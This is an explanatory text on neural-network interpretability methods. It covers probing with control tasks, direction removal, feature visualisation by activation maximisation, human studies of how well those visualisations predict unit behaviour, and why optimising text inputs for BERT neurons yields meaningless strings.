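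Deleting one direction gave misleading results on all three tasks. On brackets, it lowered a small transformer's task accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. On parity and rearrangements, it lowered the networks' accuracy by at most about 5%, which would suggest that they did not need the information. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, up to 100 of the 128. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, the average loss was now 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of less than 4%.

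The clearest case is a network called Mamba-2 on the parity task. After about 66 directions were removed, a new probe was right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the network lost 97% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions did not reduce its accuracy. In many other cases, the procedure reached its limit before a new probe's accuracy fell to near chance. One type of network, the LSTM, lost almost all its ability to track parity even though a new probe was still 86% accurate. This shows that the LSTM depended on the deleted directions, but not that the parity information was gone.

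Jiang also tested two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on parity. They lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance, compared with less than 3% when random directions were removed instead. But across the parity and bracket tasks, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, so the removal was incomplete in most cases.

The most accurate probe and the most damaging deletion of a direction were at different layers. For brackets in Pythia, the best probe was at layer 11, with an accuracy of 98.8%, but deleting a direction caused the largest drop, about 30 points, at layer 7. Probe accuracy alone is therefore not enough for choosing the layer at which to change a model's behaviour.

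If deleting one direction harms the network, the network is sensitive to that direction. A researcher who claims that the network depends on the information a probe reads also has to show that a newly trained probe fails after the deletion and that deleting random directions does much less harm. Even then, the claim covers only information that a linear probe can read. In one of Jiang's training runs, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to chance, yet the network still solved the parity task. The network may have kept the information in a non-linear form.

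### When a probe fails

A linear probe can also miss information that the activations contain. Suppose a property holds when exactly one of two features is present. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then positive examples, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are negative. No straight line separates the two groups, but a probe with a small hidden layer can separate them.

It is hard to tell whether a larger probe has found information that a simple probe cannot read or has learned the task itself. In another test on ELMo, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe without a hidden layer scored 89.0%, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. They concluded that the simple probe could not read some of the information about sentence structure. But the larger probe also scored 92.0% on the control task, so it may have learned part of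 the task itself.

Sometimes a probe's poor result is clearly due to the probe or its training data. In six of the 11 languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, a probe on BERT predicted parts of speech no better than a probe on fixed word vectors. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.23 for the word-vector probe. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information as the word vectors, because they identify the word and also reflect its context, so the probe failed to extract it.

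A negative result is more useful if the researcher knows how strong a signal the probe could have detected. The researcher can find this out by adding an artificial signal to the activations and increasing it until the test succeeds. In simulations, Braun's test detected 80% of signals that raised accuracy by one or two points between the embeddings and the best layer. The test found nothing in real models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, each of which appeared once or twice. Those models may have kept no trace of the questions, or one too weak for the test to detect.

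Probes need labelled examples, so the choice of concepts also depends on the data available. Belinkov notes that researchers often rely on existing datasets, which are mostly in English and cover a limited range of properties. He describes a partial solution by Michael, Botha and Tenney, in which the probe still needs a label to start from but forms its own groups of examples while learning to predict it. Some groups matched familiar categories such as people, and others were categories that common datasets don't label.

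### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a direction in a language model deserves the label "food". The task is to decide whether a word refers to food in its sentence, which sometimes depends on context, as with "turkey" and "date". Half of the test words refer to food. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin for each distinct word and uses the result as that word's label wherever it appears.

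| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 91 | 63 | 28 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 93 | 90 | 3 |

The activations are enough for both probes to predict the label. The larger probe could have memorised words, so its 2-point lead isn't evidence of extra information about food. The linear probe is much less likely to have memorised words, and the researcher keeps its direction as a candidate.

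A classifier that receives only the word itself, without the sentence, scores 84%. The linear probe scores 7 points higher, which suggests that it also uses context. If the two scores had been equal, "words that often refer to food" would have been a safer label.

The researcher then deletes the direction, and the model's accuracy at predicting the next word in recipes falls from 52% to 51%. A new probe still scores 90%, so this small drop doesn't show that the model has no use for information about food. When the researcher removes 30 directions, a new probe scores 51% and the model's accuracy on recipes falls to 38%. Removing 30 random directions instead leaves the model's accuracy at 51%.

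The model therefore seems to depend on information at this layer that distinguishes food from other things, or on something closely correlated with it. The original direction is only one of several that carry this information. "Food" is a reasonable label for what the direction detects, but the label does not imply that changing this direction alone would much affect what the model writes about food.

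## Optimising an image for a unit, and testing it against real images

Activation maximisation requires only the network, without the labelled examples that a probe needs or a corpus to search. The researcher labels the unit by looking at the image that the optimisation produces. The method suits images better than text because it relies on making tiny changes to the input, which is possible with pixels but not with tokens.

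### Climbing towards the best image

Most versions of the search look for

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty for implausible images. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and "argmax" means the image for which the whole expression is largest. The search goes as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient, which lists how fast the expression would change with each pixel value. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.
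3. Move every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the expression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Erhan and colleagues used a fixed limit instead of a penalty. After each step, they rescaled the image so that its norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, equalled the average norm in their dataset.

For a unit that only adds up weighted pixels, f(x) = w·x, the answer takes one line. If ‖x‖ must equal c, then

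w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ = c‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and x. The cosine is largest, at 1, when x points the same way as w, so x* = c·w/‖w‖. Take an "image" of two pixels, with w = (3, 4) and c = 10. Then ‖w‖ = 5, x* = (6, 8) and the activation is 18 + 32 = 50.

Gradient ascent approaches this image in small steps. The gradient of w·x is w itself, so starting from (0, 10), where the activation is 40, adding the gradient once gives (3, 14). Rescaling to length 10 gives about (2.1, 9.8), with an activation of 45.4. The next step reaches 47.9, and later ones approach 50. A penalty can lead to the same image, because w·x − λ‖x‖² is largest at x = w/(2λ), which is (6, 8) when λ = 0.25.

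The best image for a linear unit in the first layer is a picture of its own weights. Deeper units aren't linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search may stop at a local peak, where every small change lowers the activation although a better image exists elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts per unit, on networks trained on small images of digits or patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

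The researcher also has to decide what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, usually chose a whole channel. A direction can be maximised too, because its activation also has a gradient. For output units, Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising a class's raw score than by maximising its probability, which depends on the scores of all the classes. This is possibly because the search can make "dog" more probable by lowering the other classes' scores, without adding anything dog-like to the image.

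### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without a penalty or other restraint, the search usually raises the activation but fills the image with fine, high-contrast speckle in which a person can recognise little or nothing.

The search has a great deal of freedom because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values it can change. Suppose that changing any one value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds only 0.0001 to the activation. Changing all of them in the right direction then adds about 15, although a person would barely see the difference. Olah and colleagues think the speckle is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer.

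Researchers don't fully understand why checkerboard patterns appear in optimised images, but they suspect layers that skip pixels. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter, while the pixels in between fall under only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger on every second pixel, and following it produces the checkerboard.

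The speckle does activate the unit, so the search worked. But it is useless for labelling what the unit responds to in photographs, which do not contain such patterns. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to restrict the search to plausible images, and each method relies on its designer's assumptions about what is plausible.

### What each remedy adds and assumes

A smoothness penalty is based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar values. One version, a form of total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbours. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1, so this version discourages speckle. A gradual change from 0 to 1 in three equal steps has a penalty of only 1/3, so it also discourages sharp edges. The image optimised for a unit that detects edges may therefore be blurred. Blurring the image after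 each step has the same drawback, although some filters blur flat areas and preserve edges.

Before each step, the program randomly moves, rotates or resizes the image slightly, on the assumption that a real feature survives a small movement. An eye or a wheel still looks like one after moving by a pixel, but a pattern that alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next turns into its opposite, so a change that helped in one position hurts in the other. Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

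Olah and colleagues also changed what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that alternate every pixel or two. They stored the image as a list of wave strengths, called a Fourier code, and multiplied each by a factor that is larger for broad waves, which are much stronger in photographs. If the factor is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, the same change in the code changes the broad wave's strength ten times as much. They treated the colours in a similar way, since the red, green and blue values of photographs tend to rise and fall together.

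This code can still represent every image, so the best image stays the same, but the search takes a different path, which changes the peak it is likely to reach. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the code only speeds up the search or also acts as a restraint. It still seemed to reduce the speckle when all other restraints were switched off.

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a second network, an image generator trained on real pictures. The generator G turns a code h into an image, and the search looks for the code that maximises the unit's activation, f(G(h)). According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), the code has 4,096 numbers, and searching over codes gave much better images than searching over pixels directly.

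These pictures can look almost like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. If a unit responds only to whiskers, and the generator has learned to draw whiskers only on cats, the picture will show a whole cat and the label "cat" will seem justified. Real examples have the same problem. The generator also worked less well for some network designs than for others, so it is risky to compare two networks by how good their pictures look.

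### Methods for larger networks

Olah and colleagues developed their settings on Inception v1, also known as GoogLeNet, and the settings did not carry over well to larger networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues found that images optimised for a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, had far more energy at high spatial frequencies (fine detail) than photographs do. Adding more random shifts did not help.

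Their method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude (its strength) from its phase (where its peaks and troughs lie). People recognise objects mainly by phase, so MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. Speckle cannot build up because the fine waves cannot grow stronger. MACO needs no λ, and its only random changes at each step are cropping the image and adding noise.

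Fel and colleagues made a picture for each of 500 object classes and showed the pictures to six other classifiers. For pictures made from a ResNet, these classifiers recognised the intended class 82 to 97% of the time with MACO and 20 to 64% with the older frequency-based method. This shows that the pictures contain features that other networks also use, which is helpful for a label such as "white shark". However, a picture that correctly revealed a quirk of one network could score badly on this test.

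Making an image more realistic and easier to read can also reduce how strongly it activates the unit. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's cropping and noise, the class score that the images reached rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like real ones. They also warn that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network well, and that showing a false cue the network relies on may require an image unlike any photograph.

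In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the activations of real images instead of maximising the unit's activation. They collect real images that activate the unit strongly, then optimise a new image until its activations in several layers have the same spread of values as those of the real ones. This makes repeated patterns less likely, because an image with many eyes would produce too many high values in any channel that detects eyes. For units inside the network, they also weight each activation by its relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, an image for a unit that detects beaks might contain grass, because birds often stand on it.

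In the VITAL paper's tests, which included a study with human users, the method's pictures were easier to understand than those from earlier methods. However, the method starts from top-activating examples, so it has the same gaps as the collection they came from. If every strongly activating image in the collection shows a beak in profile, the procedure will give no sign that the unit also responds to beaks seen from the front.

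### Can people predict a unit's behaviour from the pictures?

Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, people who see optimised images should be good at predicting how the unit responds to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction on channels of Inception v1.

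Each participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The reference images were either all real or all optimised using the method of Olah and colleagues. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each extreme of activation, and the participant had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

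Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with real ones. They were also more confident with real images and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, they were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with real ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weak ones, the figures were about 65% and 73%. People with experience of such networks did no better than others, and channels that researchers had picked out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

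One objection is that real reference images had an unfair advantage, because the questions were about real images too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on real inputs. This seems right for someone writing a label to use on photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether optimised images would be better for predicting responses to unusual inputs, such as a dog's eye on a plain background.

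*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder and more direct test of whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. The researchers took a photograph that activates a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the unit more. If a unit responds to a dog's eye, someone who knows this will choose the copy in which the eye is visible, but someone who only knows that the unit has to do with dogs may choose wrongly.

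| Help available | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Nine optimised images | 68 |
| Nine real images | 66–67 |
| Five real and four optimised images | 66–67 |
| Real images, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67 |
| No reference images | 60 |
| Simple rule: keep the main object visible | 63 |
| Simple rule: cover the area with less contrast | 63 |

The margins of error for the human scores are about three to five points, so the four kinds of image were equally helpful, and none helped much. People can score 60% without any information about the unit, probably because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. The two researchers who designed the test scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. The patches had a fixed size and shape, which limited how precisely they could cover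 the part that matters.

Real images no longer did better than optimised ones in this test, which partly fits the argument of Olah and colleagues that optimised images isolate what causes a unit to respond. If that argument is right, however, optimised images should have done clearly better, but they did not.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with 174 people and found that MACO's pictures did help. The odds of a right answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high as with no pictures, while pictures from the older method made no significant difference. However, the units were output units for classes such as "broccoli" and "hot dog", so participants only had to recognise the object in the picture. The study shows that MACO is better than the older method, but it had no group that saw real images, so it doesn't show whether MACO's pictures help more than real ones.

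### Larger networks and newer tests

In their 2023 study of scale, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with two photographs on nine image networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With real images, people were right about 80% of the time, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Real images helped people more than optimised ones did for every network compared. Optimised images also tended to help less with networks that classify more accurately.

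Training a ResNet to resist adversarial examples reduced the gap. Optimised images from this network were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet, as one would expect if the speckle and adversarial examples have a common cause, but real images were still much better.

In the original test, the two photographs come from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues made the test slightly harder by using slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile, where only 1% of images activate the unit more. Accuracy dropped a lot with real images and fell almost to chance with optimised ones. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so the new photographs were not a separate kind of image. A person who has learned what a unit's most extreme images look like may therefore know very little about its ordinary behaviour.

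Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that even the easy version of the test has a flaw. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still did better than guessing, choosing correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. Scores from this test are therefore too high, and by different amounts for different networks. In the 2023 study, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline.

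This flaw probably doesn't explain the advantage of real images over optimised ones. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, some participants still did better with real images even though they saw no weakly activating images that could help them rule out an answer.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants studied an SAE latent through a MACO picture, nine real images and heatmaps showing where the latent was active. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active, or described the latent in their own words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median click scored between 71 and 86, depending on the network. Participants were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, the network with the lowest click score, so confidence in a label is a poor sign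 that it is right. Because everyone saw optimised and real images together, we can't tell from this study how much the optimised ones contributed.

### Does the network process the picture like a photograph?

An optimised image might activate the "cat" unit through a different path in the network than photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues devised a check for this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) and applied it to the output units of Inception v1, whose correct labels are known.

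At each layer, they compared the activations that pairs of images produce. As a measure of similarity, they used rank correlation, which is 1 if two images put the layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They computed the average similarity for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (s₁), two photographs of different classes (s₀), and an optimised image with a photograph of its class (s). The score for a layer is

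(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Suppose photographs of cats have a similarity of 0.50 to each other and 0.30 to photographs of other things, and the optimised cat has a similarity of 0.32 to photographs of cats. Its score is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that, in this layer, the optimised image is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to each other, and a score of 0 would mean that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other things are.

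The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because an optimised image can have strange colours and textures and still show a cat. Differences in the middle layers are more worrying, since units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects. If the optimised image showed ears and paws in a form the network recognises, it should activate the same middle-layer units as real ears and paws.

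Geirhos and colleagues conclude that images optimised for a unit do not explain how the network processes photographs. Their evidence comes from output units in one network, using the 2017 method, so it may not apply to every newer method. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run the same check, which can give reason to doubt a method but cannot prove it reliable.

### What a maximum leaves open

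Another limit is mathematical, and better pictures would not remove it. Suppose the search works perfectly, so the researcher knows which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and both activation values. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well anyone could then predict the unit's activation on a new image.

A trivial guess, halfway between a unit's lowest and highest activations, is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation from the two images that produce these extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same extreme images and activations that behaves so differently in between that the same prediction must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

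Two units can have the same minimum and maximum but respond very differently in between. Suppose units A and B each take a single input x between 0 and 1, and both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. Unit A reaches only 0.01 by x = 0.99, then rises steeply, while unit B reaches 0.99 by x = 0.01, then levels off. At x = 0.5, A's activation is about 0.005 and B's is about 0.995, so making the same prediction for both would be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. If x measured how much an image resembles a dog, activation maximisation would produce the same image for both units, even though A would respond strongly only to a near-perfect dog and B would respond strongly to anything slightly like one.

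Knowing more about the unit can help. If a unit is linear and has only one input, its two extremes determine every activation in between. With two or more inputs, the extremes are not enough, even if the unit is known to be linear. For example, two linear units with weights (6, 1) and (1, 6) and inputs between 0 and 1 both reach their highest activation, 7, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0), but on the input (1, 0) their activations are 6 and 1. Under a limit on the norm, the two units would have different optimal images, because the optimal image for a linear unit then points along its weights. This reasoning does not apply to units deep in a network, because they are not linear.

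The theorem limits what optimised images can guarantee, but they can still be informative in practice. Participants who scored 82% with them had clearly learned something, and the units of trained networks may behave more regularly than the worst cases in the proof. Even so, the theorem means that a convincing picture can't confirm a label by itself, however good the method becomes. The same limit applies to the strongest real examples, though it is easy to sample real images from the rest of the unit's activation range too.

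### Using the pictures to suggest labels

Geirhos and colleagues advise using optimised images to explore what a unit might respond to, not to confirm a label, and always alongside real examples. Olah and colleagues made a similar point in 2017, writing that feature visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualisations, so an outside auditor should not rely on them.

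One of their own examples shows how exploration can work. The optimised image for a channel in Inception v1 contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the label "tops of dogs' heads". They then optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so "dog fur" seemed more likely. Real examples broadly supported this label, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur.

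Asking for different images can also reveal a polysemantic unit, as it did for another channel, where the images showed cats, foxes and cars. But requiring the images to differ can introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, so each new element needs its own check. A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to fur and not to eyes can cover the eyes in a few photographs and measure whether the activation falls.

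It is less clear that adding optimised images makes a label more accurate. In the test with covered patches, a mixture of real and optimised images did no better than either kind alone. The case for using both is that they have different flaws, so a label that fits both has passed two different tests. When two things often occur together in real images, it can be hard to tell which one the unit responds to, and optimised images can contain patterns that no photograph has.

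Computing time is another reason to be selective. Görgün and colleagues report that MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds per image, while VITAL takes about 40 seconds for an output unit and two to three minutes for a unit inside the network. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units, so making one MACO image for each would take about two days. It makes sense to collect real examples for every unit first, and to optimise images only for units whose examples fit more than one label.

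## Why optimising text inputs gives meaningless strings

An optimised image can look strange but still show fur or wheels. The same procedure on a language model tends to give results like "fuscous, sicilian, snails", the three words closest to the optimised input for one BERT neuron in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar et al., 2023).

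Optimising a text input can produce a meaningless string for four reasons. First, text is discrete, but the search moves through a continuous space and ends at a point that matches no word. Second, replacing that point with the nearest word loses the activation. Third, nothing in the search favours readable text. Fourth, some neurons respond to things that no short phrase describes. Better search methods can help with the first three problems, but not with the fourth.

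### There is nothing between two words

A pixel can turn from green to red in small steps, and the activation changes a little at each one. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that the word "green" cannot turn into the word "red" this way, because nothing in between makes sense.

BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so a researcher looking for the single token that most activates a feature can try them all. But there are about 2.6 × 10²² strings of five tokens, and searching that many requires a gradient as a guide. A gradient is only useful if the input can change by small amounts.

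Embeddings can change by small amounts, so gradient ascent can adjust their values directly, as it does with pixels. But the vocabulary occupies only 30,522 points in a 768-dimensional space, and nothing constrains gradient ascent to end at one of them.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the problem. Token A has the embedding (1, 1) and token B has (3, 0). The unit is linear with weights w = (1, 1), so its activation is the sum of the two coordinates, which is 2 for A and 3 for B. If the search can use any vector with a length of up to 30, the best one points along w, as it did for linear units with images:

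x* = 30 · (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (21.2, 21.2)

Its activation is about 42.4. The search has found the true maximum, but neither token is anywhere near it.

### The nearest word may be the wrong word

To get text out of this, the researcher has to replace the optimised vector with a nearby token, a step often called snapping. "Nearby" can mean several things:

| | A = (1, 1) | B = (3, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
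| Activation | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine with the optimum (higher is closer) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Distance from the optimum (lower is closer) | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Dot product with the optimum (higher is closer) | 42.4 | 63.6 |

Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it selects A, which points in exactly the same direction as the optimum, although B activates the unit more. Distance selects B, but only because the optimum is so long. With a limit of 3, the length of B, the optimum would be about (2.1, 2.1) and A would be closer. The dot product selects B in both cases. For a linear unit, it always selects the best token, because the optimum is a multiple of w. Units deep in a network aren't linear, so none of these measures is reliable for them. Even the best token here gives an activation of only 3, compared with 42.4 for the optimum.

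Nearest words can mislead even when a vector lies very close to them. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues showed this in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) using soft prompts, which are trainable vectors placed before a text, as in the prompting probe. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, with a penalty for distance from a text chosen in advance. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences, and one was a line of computer code.

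When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the penalty lowered average accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the words nearest to the soft prompts had a 98% overlap score with the chosen texts. Soft prompts whose nearest words described the real task did no better than those whose nearest words were irrelevant to it, so a person could not have learned what the vectors did by reading those words.

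Khashabi and colleagues explain that each word is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors, which fill a whole region of the embedding space. These vectors enter the network before its first layer, so every later layer can amplify small differences between them. The effect was weaker for very short prompts, and with only four tokens it was hard to both match the chosen text and keep the accuracy.

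*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) gives some evidence that optimised prompts can be meaningful. It reports that the five words nearest to a trained prompt vector form tight groups with related meanings, and presents this as a sign that the vectors are "word-like". However, when training started from the name of a class, that name often remained among the nearest words, so some of the meaning may come from the starting point. In an example on the project page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the tokens nearest to a prompt trained for conciseness were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosine similarities of about 0.09.

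### Mixing words: the Gumbel-softmax

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had some success with a method that keeps the search closer to real words. They used Imaginet, a small network they trained on about 566,000 image captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene.

The first method, optimising embeddings directly, produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word. The other methods optimise a mixture of words. Looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. If the entries can take other values, the input becomes a weighted sum of embeddings, and the weights can change gradually.

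Without restrictions, this has the same problem as before. A weight of 21.2 on token A and 0 on token B gives exactly the optimum in the example above. The softmax function prevents this by turning any list of scores z into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In an example with two tokens, A gives an activation of 2 and B gives 3. If A has weight p and B has weight 1 − p, the activation is 2p + 3(1 − p). This is highest when all the weight is on B, so optimising the weights selects the token with the higher activation.

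But with a non-linear unit, a mixture of tokens can produce a higher activation than any single token. Suppose a unit's activation is the smaller of the input's two coordinates, and the tokens are C = (4, 0) and D = (0, 4). Each token alone gives an activation of 0, but an equal mixture of the two is (2, 2), which gives 2. The search would settle on this mixture, and replacing it with either token would reduce the activation to 0.

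The Gumbel-softmax is meant to push the search towards single words. It adds random noise g to the logarithms of the weights and divides by a number τ, the temperature:

p′ = softmax[(log p + g)/τ], where g = −log(−log u)

Here u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each token. The temperature controls how evenly the weight is spread. For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and leaving out the noise, the weights are:

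| Temperature | "pizza" | "sandwich" | "fangs" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

As *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains, samples become one-hot as the temperature approaches 0 and uniform as it grows. The search starts at a high temperature, where it can explore mixtures of words, and the temperature is then lowered slowly, a process called annealing, until each position holds a single word. Because of the noise, the largest weight in p′ sometimes goes to a less likely word. In the example, "fangs" has a weight of 0.09 in p, so it receives the largest weight in p′ in about 9% of draws.

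Poerner and colleagues compared all these methods with a search through captions for the five-word sequence that activates a unit most. Optimising embeddings, unrestricted weights or plain softmax weights could not compete with the captions. The Gumbel-softmax beat them, and the difference was highly significant in both halves of the network. Three of their examples are:

| Unit | Best sequence in the captions | Best sequence from the Gumbel-softmax |
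| --- | --- | --- |
| A unit in the visual half | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.4) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.5) |
| The output unit for "race" | finish line at a horse (9.5) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.3) |
| The output unit for "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.3) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.5) |

The misspellings come from the captions. None of the optimised sequences is a sentence, but a labeller could still use them. The first is mostly about food. The second shows that the "race" unit responds to motorbikes as well as horses, which the best caption did not show. The third ends in "under an", which suggests that the half of the network that predicts words has learned some grammar. Sequences optimised for units in the visual half rarely contained words like "a" and "and".

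### The same method fails on BERT

BERT is much more complex than Imaginet, and Bäuerle and Wexler could not get the Gumbel-softmax to work reliably on it. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, so the search only had to improve on a good input. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish. Other runs often ended with a lower activation than they started with. Changing a single word sometimes worked, but changing whole sentences did so less often.

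To find out why, researchers let the search change one word and compared the result with that of trying every word in the vocabulary. In one sentence, the best word was "hands", but the search gave it a very low weight early on and could not return to it later. By the end, the only options left were the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly.

Adding a third token, H = (1.5, 1.5), to the last example shows how this can happen. On the unit that takes the smaller coordinate, H scores 1.5 while C and D each score 0, so H is the best single token. But an equal mixture of C and D scores 2, and moving any weight from them to H lowers the score, so the search drops H. When the temperature falls and the search has to choose one token, only C and D are left.

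The search has difficulty raising a token's weight once it is close to zero. With softmax weights, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight. A token with a weight of 0.0001 therefore gets a near-zero gradient, even if it would activate the feature strongly on its own.

Bäuerle and Wexler found a second problem in a sentence where the word "for" strongly activated a neuron. None of the tokens with the most similar embeddings activated the neuron much, and none would have been among the 30 best words for that position. Gradient ascent needs a slope that leads up to the peak. If a neuron responds to one word but not to words with similar embeddings, the slope may begin only very close to that word.

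The method did better at reconstructing a known sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially for early layers. It started from a random sentence of the same length and searched for an input that would reproduce those activations. In some layers, the search replaced words with others of similar meaning, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues".

The relaxation can therefore work on BERT. One likely reason for the difference is that matching a whole layer means matching hundreds of numbers at every position, which rules out most wrong inputs. A search that targets a single neuron only has to raise one number, which very different inputs can do.

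### Optimised inputs for 924 neurons

Baeumel and colleagues let the search end at any input vector, whether or not it matched a word, and measured how far the results were from words. They randomly sampled a tenth of the neurons in each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in all. For each neuron, they optimised a single input vector between BERT's start and end markers, with no penalties. They also ran every word in the vocabulary through BERT to find the one that activated the neuron most.

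| | Optimised input | Best real word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Mean cosine with the nearest word | 0.12 | 1 |
| Mean length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The optimised vectors are only 1.3 times as long as those of the best words but produce an activation 33 times as high, so most of the gain must come from their direction.

A cosine of 0.12 is very low. In the same space, "sofa" has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". If BERT's word vectors were 30,522 independent random directions in 768 dimensions, another random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of them. Real word vectors aren't independent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the nearest word to an optimised input may be nearly arbitrary.

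For 99.7% of the 924 neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

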